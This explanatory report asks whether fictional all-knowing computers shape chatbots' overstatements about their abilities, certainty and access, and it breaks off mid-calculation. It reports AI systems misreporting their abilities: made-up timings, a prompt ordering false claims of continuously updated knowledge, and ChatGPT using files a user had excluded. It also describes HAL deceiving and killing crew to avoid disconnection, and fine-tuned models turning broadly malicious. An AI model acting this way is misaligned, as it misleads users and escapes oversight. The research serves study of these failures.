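# How fictional images of computers shape language models' self-presentation and honesty

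## The question and the terms needed to follow it

Large language models are programs that learn to produce text by training on an enormous amount of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. These chatbots sometimes write about themselves, including what they can do, how sure they are, and what they have looked up. Some of these statements are wrong, and sometimes they overstate the chatbot's abilities, certainty or research. Fiction has long featured computers that present themselves as having complete information and making no errors, such as HAL 9000 in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. This report calls such a machine an "all-knowing computer". Language models learn from text that contains these stories, and some companies have modelled products on the computers in them. The question is whether the fiction contributes to chatbots' false claims about themselves.

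In October 2024 a user asked a commercial chatbot what time it was in Tokyo, and it answered 3:47 in the afternoon. The user asked whether it was sure, and pointed out that it had no real-time access. The chatbot apologised, agreed that it had no live data, and said it should not have given a specific time. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025), a philosophical paper on why chatbots assert things they cannot know, prints the exchange without naming the model. The apology is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it looks, because the user had already told the chatbot that it had no real-time access.

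### Powers, certainty and access

A model's self-presentation is whatever it says or implies about what it is, what it can do, what it knows and what it has done. An overstatement is a claim to more than the system has. The Tokyo reply contains three overstatements. It implies that the system can tell the time (an ability), that it had the current time (access to information), and, by its flat wording, that the answer was not in doubt (certainty). These often occur separately, and each must be checked against different facts.

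To check a chatbot's claim about its powers, we need to know whether it can do the task at all. In the spring of 2026, a TikTok user asked ChatGPT's voice mode to time him running a mile. It could not run a timer, so it made up a result. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, watched the video on a podcast, called the fault a known issue and said he thought a fix might take another year, as Tech Newsday's *OpenAI acknowledges ChatGPT voice model cannot track time* (2026) reported that April. The user then played Altman's answer to the chatbot. According to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says It’ll Take Another Year*, it replied, "I definitely have a time capability", and gave a time of 7 minutes and 42 seconds for a second run, which the user had declared finished almost as soon as it began. The voice mode ran on a model from the era of GPT-4o, a 2024 system, as Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing GPT‑Live*.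 OpenAI replaced it in July, and the company's announcement, *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), credits the new design with "a better sense of time".

Access depends on what information had reached the system when it answered. In DeVilling's other example, a chatbot with no shipping data is asked when a parcel will arrive and promises it within three to five business days. This example is slightly flawed because the reply also mentions typical shipping times, which shows what the estimate is based on. A later variant in the same paper, "Your package arrives Tuesday", is a clearer example.

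Developers can fix some of these failures by giving models tools. A chatbot with a clock tool can look up the time, though Slashdot, summarising a report in The Verge, describes ChatGPT giving a right answer, a confident wrong one and a polite refusal within minutes of each other. Models may also fail to use the information they have. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave five models a clock tool and an old conversation in which the user had booked, for instance, a medical check-up for 6 May. They set the clock to a month or more after the appointment and had the user return to ask for advice about the evening. The models reliably checked the clock, but many still told the user to get ready for the appointment, in some cases after noting in their reasoning that the date had passed. The error disappeared when the researchers stated plainly in the prompt that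 the date was over.

Certainty is harder to judge from a single reply, because one right or wrong answer doesn't show how often a model is right at a given level of confidence. On *MSQA* (2026), a test of factual questions from many languages and cultures, most models were right only 20 to 50% of the time when they gave a confidence above 90%.

### How developers make a chatbot

Fiction could enter at more than one stage of a model's making. The first stage is pretraining, in which the model receives the opening of a document, such as a book, a news article or a forum thread, and predicts the next piece of text. The training process adjusts the model to improve its predictions, and repeats this across a very large collection of documents. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains that such prediction demands a lot of the model. To continue a worked solution to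 347 × 28, a model needs some grasp of long multiplication. To continue a story about a man whose ex-colleague wants him to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, it needs some grasp of his motives. Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, call the characters that a model learns to simulate in this way "personas", and they include "real and fictional AI systems" among them.

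A base model is a language model that has only been through pretraining. It continues text and has no fixed role. Given a question, it may answer or it may add more questions, as an exam paper would. A user can still turn it into a crude assistant by writing a transcript between a human and a helpful "Assistant", stopping where the Assistant is about to speak, and letting the model continue. Marks and colleagues mention an early version of this in which researchers placed fourteen sample conversations before the real one.

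In post-training, developers train the base model further on example dialogues, and with rewards for replies they prefer, until it answers as an assistant by default. The character whose replies it then produces is called the Assistant persona. Fine-tuning means any further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Experimenters often use it because it is far cheaper than pretraining a model from scratch.

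A chat is still one long run of text to the model. A chat template structures that text as a conversation by inserting hidden markers that show whose turn it is. Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, shows in its guide *Chat templates* that two chat models built from the same base model can use quite different markers, and warns that using the wrong ones makes performance drastically worse. If the marker that opens the assistant's turn is missing, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. The Assistant is therefore a part in a script, and the model has to infer from its training what sort of speaker the Assistant is.

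Developers can add to the script with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. In the guide's example, the instruction is to answer in the style of a pirate. When asked how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting, the model explains in pirate talk that the answer is none. A persona prompt is an instruction like this one, to answer as a named character or a type of person.

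System prompts also carry facts. One version of Anthropic's *System prompts* gives the current date as an example of what the company tells Claude at the start of every conversation in its apps; a newer version of the page mentions instead Anthropic's current models and products. Neither applies to programmers who reach Claude through the company's programming interface. The same model may therefore know today's date in one place and not in another, and a claim such as "I know what day it is" can be true or false depending on text that the user never sees. (The date alone would not have helped with Tokyo, which needed the hour.)

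A model's self-model is, loosely, whatever it has learned that governs how it describes and predicts itself. This could be a detailed internal picture or just a set of verbal habits. The term does not imply awareness.

### Inaccurate and dishonest self-descriptions

The Tokyo reply may not be a lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, follows a standard definition of lying as stating something one believes to be false, intending the listener to accept it as true. The test compares what a model states under pressure with what it states when prompted neutrally for its belief. A mismatch between the two counts against the model's honesty, while a false belief counts only against its accuracy. A model that is mistaken about its own abilities can therefore describe them incorrectly without being dishonest.

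A language model without a clock could still state a time when asked, because it learned from text in which people had watches and often answered that question with a time. A model that continues text in the usual way will do the same. It can do this without registering that it has no clock, let alone hiding the fact. Slashdot's summary reports that the AI specialist Yervant Kulbashian compares a language model to a castaway on an island with plenty of books and no watch. Training that rewards guessing may also make a model more likely to give a time.

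Tests of how models estimate time suggest this kind of ignorance. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) tested models on 68 tasks and found that they could estimate reasonably well how long a task takes a human, but not how long it would take them. In *Why can't agents tell the time?* (2026), a software developer writing as PHP Boy Scout describes an AI agent that reported having used about fifty minutes of a ninety-minute allowance when only four had passed. He thinks the agent had never checked a clock, and doubts that it was lying. This is one person's interpretation of one incident, but it is consistent with the test results.

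Researchers disagree about whether language models can lie at all. DeVilling holds that they have no beliefs or intentions, so their false claims are never lies. He classes these claims as "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning speech produced without regard to whether it is true. *The MASK Benchmark* takes the opposite view, that evidence is mounting for models having beliefs in a meaningful sense. This view has the advantage of being testable on each model, though the test relies on asking the model what it believes. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), another study of deception in language models, cautions that such self-reports do not directly establish an internal belief.

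*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, applies honesty norms only to sincere assertions, meaning first-person claims that something is true. If a user asks Claude to play an infallible computer and it says in that role that it has never made a mistake, the statement is false but does not violate those norms. A company may also give Claude a product persona with a different name (the document's example is "Aria from TechCorp"), but may not have it give users false information that could deceive them. The document lists being truthful and being calibrated as separate duties, so a model that believes everything it writes can still fail the second by sounding much surer than it should.

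### Calibration

A model's stated confidence is the probability it gives, in words or numbers, that its answer is right. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. If a well-calibrated model marks a hundred answers "80% sure", about eighty of them should be correct.

The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into groups by stated confidence, often ten groups of equal width (0 to 10%, 10 to 20%, and so on). Within each group they take the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers. Then they average the gaps, giving each group a weight in proportion to its size. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) writes it this way:

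$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\,\bigr|$$

Here *B* is the number of groups, *N* is the total number of answers, and *n_b* is the number of answers in group *b*. The term acc(*b*) is the share of answers in group *b* that are right, and conf(*b*) is the group's average stated confidence.

Suppose a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and gets six right, a gap of 30 points between its confidence and its accuracy. It also gives thirty answers at 60% confidence and gets fifteen right, a gap of 10 points. ECE weights each gap by that group's share of the forty answers, so the model's ECE is ¼ × 30 + ¾ × 10 = 15 points.

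For comparison, *MSQA* reports an ECE of 34.1 points on its questions for OpenAI's GPT-5.2-high, the best-calibrated model it singles out, and 68.2 for Qwen3-Next, a Chinese model.

ECE has two limits as a measure of overstatement. It ignores direction, so a model that is 90% sure and right 60% of the time scores the same as one that is 60% sure and right 90% of the time, though only the first overstates its confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model can also get a perfect score by always stating its overall accuracy as its confidence, even if it can't tell which of its answers are right. The model in the example got 21 of its 40 answers right, so saying "52.5%" every time would have reduced its ECE to zero while giving users no idea which answers to trust.

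A model's wording can mislead even when its confidence is well calibrated. DeVilling imagines a model that is 70% confident on each of fifty trivia questions and gets exactly thirty-five right, which is perfect calibration, but phrases every reply as "The answer is X." Asking the model to state its confidence as a number does not fully solve this, because the number is also generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model has learned how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often they are right when they express it. If so, it matters a good deal whose expressions of confidence the model learned from, and fictional computers are one possible source among many.

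### The claim in three links

The idea that stories about all-knowing computers make language models overstate themselves is really three claims in a row:

1. The image of the all-knowing computer is present in the text that a model learns from, or in the persona that its developers designed.
2. The model draws its self-model from that image, at least in part.
3. That self-model changes what the model claims about its powers, its certainty or its access to information.

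All three have to hold, and each needs different evidence. To show that the image is present, one can read the stories, search collections of training text, and look at what product designers wrote about their aims. This is the easiest part, but it proves little alone, because training text also contains many pirate characters and chatbots don't talk like pirates unless asked.

A model that can summarise the plot of *2001* has learned about HAL, but it may not have learned anything about itself from him. Showing that a model draws on the image when it describes itself requires evidence from inside the model or from its training. Researchers could add or remove stories about AI in the training data and see whether the model's self-descriptions change, or look for internal patterns that the Assistant persona shares with fictional machines.

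Testing the link from self-model to claims requires comparing the claims with the facts, such as whether the system had a clock, whether it could run a timer, and how many of the answers it gave with 90% confidence were right. It also requires a second version of the same model with a different self-model, because a high rate of overstatement doesn't show what caused it. One would expect the Tokyo reply from a system that had picked up the manner of an all-knowing computer, but equally from one that had picked up the manner of people with watches, or one whose trainers preferred a confident answer to "I don't know", which is DeVilling's explanation. No published experiment appears to have tested the three links together, so the evidence for or against the overall claim has to come from studies that each address part of it.

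## All-knowing computers in fiction and in product design

The best-known computers in fiction claim less about themselves than their all-knowing reputation suggests. When one does claim to be perfect, it usually turns out to be wrong later in the story. A language model trained on these stories would therefore have been trained on both the claim and its disproof.

### What the fictional computers claim

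HAL 9000 comes closest to the all-knowing type. In Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), HAL runs a spaceship bound for Jupiter. A BBC interviewer asks whether so much responsibility ever makes it less confident. HAL answers that no computer of its series has ever made a mistake or distorted information, and calls them all "foolproof and incapable of error". Later it predicts that part of the ship's antenna system will fail within 72 hours. The astronauts retrieve the part and find nothing wrong with it, and an identical computer on Earth concludes that HAL is mistaken. HAL blames human error. When the two astronauts who are awake talk about disconnecting it, HAL tries to kill everyone on board, and only one of the five survives.

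HAL, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, never claims to know everything, but it knows more than the astronauts it talks to, because Mission Control has told it the true purpose of the voyage and kept this from them. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same name, that secret causes HAL's breakdown, because HAL's makers built it to report information accurately and then ordered it to conceal some. In the novel, HAL is already being dishonest about the mission when it wrongly predicts that the antenna will fail.

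The ship's computer in *Star Trek* answers spoken questions on almost any subject in a level voice, and it hardly ever talks about itself. When it can't do something, its stock reply is "Unable to comply". In "Remember Me", a 1990 episode of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, the ship's doctor is alone in a small bubble universe and doesn't realise it. She asks the computer what the nature of the universe is, expecting to stump it, and it tells her that the universe is a spheroid region 705 metres in diameter, which is correct inside the bubble. She then asks why a ship with a mission to explore the galaxy would have a crew of one, and the computer replies that this information is not available.

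The original Star Trek series had already built a plot around people who trust the computer too much. In "Court Martial" (1967), Captain Kirk stands trial over a crewman's death, and the main evidence against him is the computer's log. His first officer, Spock, finds no mechanical fault in the computer, but then beats it at chess repeatedly. Spock programmed the chess himself and should manage no better than a draw, so he realizes that someone has tampered with the machine. The crewman turns out to be alive and to have altered the log.

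Isaac Asimov's Multivac, a giant computer in many of his stories, is perhaps the clearest counterexample. In "The Last Question" (1956), two drunk technicians ask it whether humanity could ever reverse the running-down of the universe. It prints "INSUFFICIENT DATA FOR MEANINGFUL ANSWER." Over billions of years, people ask Multivac's ever larger successors the same question and get nearly the same reply. The last successor finds the answer only after the universe has ended and it has collected and related all the data there is. It then says "Let there be light", and there is light. The computer in the story does become all-knowing, but until then it and its predecessors say that they don't have enough data to answer.

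In other stories, Asimov gives Multivac enormous access to information but also gives readers reasons to doubt it. In "All the Troubles of the World" (1958), Multivac holds data on everyone on Earth and predicts crimes before they happen. It also secretly arranges an attempt to destroy itself, because it wants to die. In "The Machine That Won the War" (1961), people credit Multivac with a victory in space, but three men who worked with it then confess to one another. The chief programmer had altered input data he didn't trust, and the technician had altered the results because he didn't trust the machine. The director trusted neither the data nor the results, so he had made the big decisions by tossing a coin.

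Douglas Adams wrote *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* as a radio comedy in 1978 and as a novel the following year. In it, the builders of a computer called Deep Thought ask it for the answer to "Life, the Universe and Everything". After seven and a half million years, it announces that the answer is forty-two. When they protest, it says it checked the answer very thoroughly and the problem is that they never knew what the question was. It can't supply the question either, but offers to design a greater computer that can. Adams is making fun of the all-knowing computer, though the joke works only on an audience that already knows the type. Deep Thought also angers two philosophers, who fear for their jobs and demand "rigidly defined areas of doubt and uncertainty".

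The other machine is the Guide itself, an electronic travel book. In the novel, much of the galaxy uses it as the standard repository of all knowledge, even though it has many omissions and much of it is "wildly inaccurate". It outsells its main rival because it is slightly cheaper and has "Don't Panic" on the cover. In the sequel, *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe* (1980), a misprint in the Guide leads tourists to believe that ravenous beasts make a good meal for visitors, when it should have said they make a good meal *of* visitors. The publishers, rather than the Guide itself, claim that the Guide is definitive and that reality is frequently inaccurate, which parodies a source that can't admit error.

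JARVIS, the talking computer in Marvel's *Iron Man* films, behaves like a butler and often urges caution. In the first film (2008), it tries to tell its owner, Tony Stark, that a test flight needs far more calculation, but he cuts it off. It is overconfident once, in *Iron Man 2* (2010), when it tells Stark that the new element he has designed is impossible to synthesise. He then makes the element with a particle accelerator he builds in his house. By the third film, a damaged JARVIS is reporting its own faults. It says that it does well for a stretch and then gets a word wrong at the end of the sentence, and it makes that mistake as it explains, saying "cranberry" instead of "word".

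Of these six machines, only HAL explicitly claims to be free of error. Deep Thought is certain of its answer but volunteers that it doesn't know the question. The *Star Trek* computer and Multivac both tell people when they don't have the information. But the machines all give short, flat answers without hedging, and all have access to a great deal of information. Their manner fairly accurately reflects what they know, because their authors have given them working libraries and sensors. A chatbot that picked up this manner without such a library would overstate what it knows, even if it had never learned to boast.

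A language model also learns about these machines from text, including novels, scripts, plot summaries, reviews, fan discussions and essays about technology, without hearing HAL's calm voice or seeing its glowing red eye. A summary of *2001* will probably mention that HAL goes wrong, but a famous line like HAL's boast can also be quoted without that context. Nobody seems to have counted which is more common in real training data.

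### How common the image is

Well before chatbots became popular, some scholars suspected that stories might reach AI systems through their data. The University of Cambridge's article *From Homer to HAL* (2019), about a research project on AI stories, quotes the argument that more diverse stories could feed into "the language and data that feeds into actual AI systems". This is a suggestion about what could happen, and the project studied stories rather than software.

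The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence published the project's main review in December 2018. According to the Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), the review examines why Western stories about intelligent machines mostly show very aggressive figures such as the Terminator, while Japanese fiction more often shows friends or tools such as Doraemon, a robot cat. It also criticises the sexualised robots of cinema. These findings concern the machines' temperament and appearance, not how often the machines think they are right.

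*Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (2019), by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, draws on 300 fictional and non-fictional works and sorts what people imagine about AI into four hopes, each with a matching fear. People hope that AI will bring longer lives but fear losing their humanity in the process. They hope for freedom from work but fear becoming obsolete. They hope that machines will satisfy their desires but fear that people will then stop needing one another. They hope for power over their enemies but fear that the machines will rise up against them.

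All eight categories describe what machines do for people or to them. HAL would presumably go under uprising and the *Star Trek* computer under freedom from work, so the scheme separates them by whether they kill people rather than by how they talk about their own knowledge. No category covers Multivac's reply of "insufficient data". The scheme serves its purpose well, but it doesn't show what share of fictional computers claim complete information or a perfect record.

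*Scary Robots* surveyed the British public on what they believe AI is and how far they accept the utopian and dystopian stories about it. The results help show which stories have stayed with people. They can't show which stories take up the most space in a model's training text, where one cult film with a busy fan forum might account for more text than a hundred forgotten novels.

The scholarship supports the view that stories about AI are plentiful and lean towards extremes, but it does not establish how common the all-knowing computer is. A useful count would record what the machine in each work claims about its powers, its certainty and its access to information, and whether those claims hold up in the story. The few famous cases above suggest that they often would not, but those cases are famous partly because their writers did something clever with the type. More formulaic stories may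 well contain more computers that are simply right about everything.

### Products that took a fictional computer as a model

Fiction can also reach a product through the people who design it. In March 2013 Amit Singhal, then the head of Google's search engine, said at the South by Southwest festival that the destiny of search was to become the *Star Trek* computer, and that Google was building it. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, wrote in his letter to shareholders for 2018 that the *Star Trek* computer had inspired the vision for the Echo speaker and its voice assistant, Alexa. Owners can set the device to respond to the word "Computer".

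Both companies seem to have wanted the conversation, in which a person asks aloud and a machine answers. Neither named infallibility as a goal in its statement. The early Alexa also told people quite often that it didn't know the answer, much as the fictional computer that inspired it would have done. Neither Google's search engine of 2013 nor the first Alexa was a large language model that could draw a self-model from stories, so these cases show only that designers had the image in mind.

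The closest case among present-day chatbots is Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Its name is a verb from Robert Heinlein's novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*, meaning to understand something completely. xAI's launch text, *Announcing Grok* (2023), describes the chatbot as "modeled after the Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy" and so "intended to answer almost anything". It adds that Grok should even do something "far harder" and suggest what questions to ask, which looks like a nod to Deep Thought.

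With the word "intended", xAI was describing an aim, and it is fairly frank in the rest of the announcement about how far Grok was from meeting it. The company calls Grok a very early product, the best it could do with two months of training, and warns that it "can still generate false or contradictory information". xAI also tested the underlying model on the 2023 Hungarian national high school mathematics exam, which was too recent to have been in the training data. The model scored 59%, a C, while OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 68%, a B.

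It isn't obvious which qualities of the Hitchhiker's Guide xAI wanted Grok to have. Fortune (2023) took the resemblance to be one of "intended breadth and tone", and the launch text emphasizes Grok's wit and "rebellious streak". Presumably xAI meant that Grok should cover everything and be funny about it. But naming a character doesn't determine what a model will take from the story. The Guide is famous for being wrong, so a model that knows Adams's books well could, for example, conclude from the comparison that it is often inaccurate too.

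The announcement's boldest claim is that Grok has "real-time knowledge of the world" through X, Musk's social network, which it calls a unique and fundamental advantage. The claim had a basis, since Grok had search tools. But searching recent posts finds what people on X are writing about the world, which may not be the same as knowledge of it.

### What xAI told Grok about itself

System prompts give a closer view, because a model receives them in every conversation. The archive elifuzz, an unofficial collection of Grok's prompts, includes several that users obtained by persuading the chatbot to repeat its instructions. The one that appears to be the oldest, from March 2024, describes Grok as inspired by the Guide and JARVIS. The same prompt makes large claims about Grok's abilities, describing it as "intended to answer almost any question" and repeating the line about real-time knowledge.

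By October 2024 the archived prompt no longer contained either fictional name, but it kept the aim of answering almost any question. It also stated that Grok doesn't know what images it can generate or what its own content restrictions are, and that it has no access to X's internal data. Another prompt, from around the turn of the year, adds that Grok can't execute code or talk in voice mode, and includes an instruction never to invent information.

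A version from January 2025 keeps that order and adds a conflicting one: "NEVER mention your knowledge cutoff date or year." A knowledge cutoff is the date at which a model's training text ends. If anyone asked, Grok was to reply that its knowledge "is continuously updated". But the same prompt tells Grok to respond to questions about events since its cutoff by asking whether the user would like it to search, which would be unnecessary if its knowledge updated by itself. A later prompt, which covers Grok 4, still states that Grok's knowledge is continuously updated, with "no strict knowledge cutoff".

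Grok overstated its access in early 2025 because xAI had instructed it to make the claim, months after the Guide had dropped out of the archived prompts. The Guide, or science fiction's talking computers generally, may still have influenced that instruction indirectly, by shaping how xAI wanted its product to sound. Commercial rivalry would explain the instruction equally well, because a chatbot with a cutoff date looks outdated next to one without.

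The Grok 4.2 prompt of 17 February 2026 omits the line about continuous updating and instead includes the instruction "Be truthful about your capabilities". It also instructs Grok not to promise what it can't do and to acknowledge uncertainty. When a user corrects it, Grok should reconsider its answer and admit that it may be wrong, even if it is confident. Mintlify's *Grok 4.2*, a separate unofficial page, reports the same rule on truthfulness about capabilities.

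References to the Guide lasted a little longer in material for programmers, who write their own system prompts. A page about Grok 3 on Apidog, a site for software developers, has a sample prompt that introduces Grok as a chatbot inspired by the Guide. The sample question is about the meaning of life, the universe and everything, and the sample reply is date-stamped February 2025. *Model Capabilities*, xAI's documentation for the newer Grok 4.7, has a sample prompt that calls Grok just "a helpful and useful AI".

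These records are not fully reliable, because a chatbot may garble its instructions when it repeats them and the company's official record has not always been complete. In July 2025, after Grok had posted antisemitic remarks, an explanation on its account attributed them to a passage of the system prompt that told it not to fear offending people who are politically correct. xAI publishes Grok's prompts, but the programmer Simon Willison searched their published history for that passage and could not find it.

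An example from the same month shows that a chatbot's description of itself can come from a source its designers did not plan. According to an xAI statement that Willison reproduces, when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, which it doesn't have, it searched the internet, found a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler", and drew on that. When users asked what it thought about something, it searched for what xAI or Musk had said on the subject. Grok took its account of itself from recent web pages about Grok, not from the Guide or JARVIS, and xAI responded by changing the prompt.

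*Hey, I'm Grok 4* (2025), a page on a Binghamton University web server that seems to be Grok's own work, is a small sign that the original inspiration outlived the early prompts. It introduces the chatbot as "Inspired by Jarvis and the Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy", lists searching the web and X among the chatbot's abilities, and describes its knowledge as "always up to date". The pairing of Jarvis and the Guide matches the March 2024 prompt very closely. Grok may have learned it in training, found it through a search, or received it from whoever asked for the page. Even if Grok learned it in training, it may have retained only a fact about its marketing, which it could know without resembling either source.

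xAI does not appear to have published a comparison of Grok with and without the prompt line about its fictional inspirations, so it is unknown whether the Guide made Grok overstate itself. The company tests Grok for what it calls "concerning propensities", and its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that it ran its evaluations with the production system prompt. This is a sensible way to learn how the product behaves, but it can't separate the effect of one sentence in the prompt from the effects of everything else that went into the model.

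### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

In Anthropic's constitution for Claude, Askell and colleagues ask the model to see itself as a new kind of entity, which can differ from humans, from earlier models, and from stereotypes and stories about AIs. They hope, based on a theory about how models acquire a character, that Claude will have something better than science fiction to draw on when it works out what it is.

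The constitution's standards for honesty would rule out most of what HAL says in its interview. Claude should be calibrated and acknowledge when it is uncertain or doesn't know. It should also meet the standards of a conscientious professional, who is honest about what they did and didn't do, how sure they are of their conclusions, and what mistakes they made. The constitution, which was written for Claude to learn from, describes Claude's abilities as already beyond human level in some respects and well below the level of human professionals in others. It also states that Claude often can't verify who it is talking to or remember earlier conversations.

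In the opening of the current online version, Askell and colleagues write that they describe Claude in human terms such as "wisdom" partly because they expect its reasoning "to draw on human concepts by default", given how much human text it learns from. The worry about fictional computers rests on a similar assumption about training text. If concepts from human writing shape how Claude reasons about itself, then concepts from stories about computers might too. But the claim that Claude draws on human concepts is the developer's expectation, not a finding.

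OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, which the company rewrote on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls it "our public description of how we want our models to behave" and organises it around five values, including honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains this value as being truthful about what the model "knows, does and is uncertain about". These three things correspond fairly well to the ways a chatbot can overstate itself. For instance, a chatbot that falsely claims to have looked something up is being untruthful about what it does.

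OpenAI's approach differs from Anthropic's. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the previous version and judged the two similar in philosophy and practice. He describes the Spec as a set of rules for action and Anthropic's constitution as emphasizing character and virtue, and he thinks this contrast has, if anything, widened. OpenAI removed or cut back instructions to be curious and to love humanity as part of what it called deleting style guidance. Mowshowitz considers this a mistake because, in his view, loving humanity is not a matter of style.

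*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the document also now calls the model GPT instead of "the assistant". The character it describes has less personality than before. If a model fills gaps in its self-description from its training text, a sparser official character might leave more room for fictional computers like HAL. That is speculation, and one could equally argue that a clear rule against overclaiming works whatever character the model adopts.

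OpenAI's text is as far from HAL on error as Anthropic's is. According to Mowshowitz, its list of the main sources of risk includes GPT's own failures, along with manipulation by third parties and harmful instructions. GPT must also support people who try to correct it or shut it down, and must flag any evidence that its own aims have gone wrong. HAL did the opposite on every point when its prediction failed and a second computer disagreed with it.

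None of this shows how the models behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that such a document is meant to give people clearer expectations of how AI systems "are intended to behave". Askell and colleagues state that the constitution plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes Claude's behaviour, but also that this behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals". Citing Reuters, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026) that OpenAI, when it released the new Spec, acknowledged that its current models do not yet fully meet it and said it is exploring new training methods to help them do so.

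## The theory that an assistant takes its traits from characters in its training text

Anthropic's hope that Claude can draw on something better than science fiction rests on a theory about where a chatbot's character comes from. Marks and colleagues described this theory in February 2026 as the "persona selection model". It holds that a chatbot's replies are the lines of a character, the Assistant, and that the language model writes them much as a novelist writes dialogue. Because the model learned to write characters from text that includes stories about computers, the Assistant could have taken some traits from HAL and similar characters, including how sure they sound. The image of the all-knowing computer could enter a model's self-model in this way.

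### Earlier versions of the idea

Marks and colleagues credit the theory to several earlier writers. One is the pseudonymous janus, whose online essay *Simulators* (2022) compares a language model to the laws of physics. Those laws govern how rocks fall and how people walk, but have no preference about either. Likewise, a model like GPT-3 can write a character with any goal without sharing it. Janus calls the model a simulator and its characters simulacra.

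Janus also argues that GPT is not an "oracle", a term in AI safety for a machine built to give true answers. Its training rewarded realistic text, and in realistic text people are often wrong. To get an oracle's answers from it, a user has to write a prompt that an oracle's answer would naturally follow. Janus quotes a Reddit user who told the AI to simulate a "supersmart version of itself" and got the correct answer straight away.

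This trick has a limit because, in janus's account, a model can simulate characters only up to its own level of ability. A model that plays an all-knowing computer can copy the computer's manner completely, but doing so gives it no extra knowledge. On questions beyond its knowledge, it would sound just as sure and be wrong more often.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, used a similar idea to explain why chatbots state falsehoods with confidence. They imagine a chatbot whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup, and which can't look anything up or find out the date. When a user asks who the world champions are, it answers France, who won in 2018. Their explanation doesn't depend on fictional computers. The chatbot is playing a knowledgeable person from 2018, who would say France without hesitating, whereas a knowledgeable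 person today would know better or admit to not knowing.

Shanahan and colleagues suggest telling different kinds of falsehood apart by asking the model the same question many times. If it is making things up, its answers will vary widely in meaning. If it is playing an honest character who has the wrong information, as with France, they will mostly agree. A model playing a liar may also give consistent answers, so the questioner should also vary what the listener knows. A dishonest car dealer, for example, would mislead one buyer about a car's age and another about its mileage, depending on what each already knew. Asking the Tokyo question repeatedly would show whether the chatbot gives a new time on every try or keeps saying 3:47.

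In *the void*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2025) argues that developers described the Assistant's character so thinly that models had to fill in the rest. In the discussion under the essay, nostalgebraist suggests that most of the noticeable traits of today's assistants are ones that people chose early on, perhaps without much thought, or that models supplied because nobody had specified anything. davidyat.es' *Signifier flotation devices* (2025), a blog post that summarises the essay, describes the character as a generally intelligent robot from science fiction and traces it to the 2021 Anthropic paper that used fourteen sample conversations.

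The same post retells a complaint from LinkedIn. A man had connected his cloud storage to ChatGPT for one task and told it not to access any other files. ChatGPT confirmed that it understood, but later used his old CV anyway. An obedient robot in a story would have given the same assurance and kept to it. ChatGPT's access depended on the connection the man had set up, so its assurance overstated its ability to keep to his instruction.

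If developers left a gap for science fiction to fill, it was probably widest in 2021, when training text described few real AI assistants. Newer models are trained on a great deal of text about ChatGPT and its rivals, and Marks and colleagues think this influences the characters they play. ChatGPT may now shape the Assistant more than HAL does.

### How training selects a character

According to the persona selection model, a language model learns many characters in pretraining, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. Marks and colleagues treat each training example, a question and a reply, as evidence about who the Assistant is. They ask what sort of character would answer the question that way, and predict that training on the example will make the Assistant more like that character.

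The theory explains some otherwise bizarre results. Researchers trained a model to write code with security holes that nobody had asked for, and it began to express a desire to harm humans or take over the world. Someone who slips security holes into code is more likely than most people to be malicious. Another model, trained to use archaic names for birds, gave the number of US states as 38. Someone who uses those names is more likely to be living in the nineteenth century. When the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code, the model did not become broadly malicious. On this theory, its code was then evidence only that the Assistant follows instructions.

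Descriptions of a character can have the same effect as examples of its speech. Berglund and others (2023) trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although its training had included no examples of Pangolin doing so. A novel could similarly teach a model how a fictional computer such as HAL behaves, but ordinary chatbots are not told to respond as that computer.

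### A worked example with invented numbers

In the strictest version of the theory, training works like updating probabilities on evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a base model assigns a probability of 0.2 to the Assistant being the all-knowing computer, 0.5 to it being a human expert and 0.3 to it being cautious software. Suppose also that, when asked a fairly hard question, the computer would say "I don't know" with probability 0.05, the expert with probability 0.3 and the software with probability 0.6. Otherwise, each would answer confidently.

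After one training example, the new weight of character *i* is its old weight *w* times the probability *p* that it would have given that reply, divided by the total for all the characters:

$$w'_i = \frac{w_i\,p_i}{\sum_j w_j\,p_j}$$

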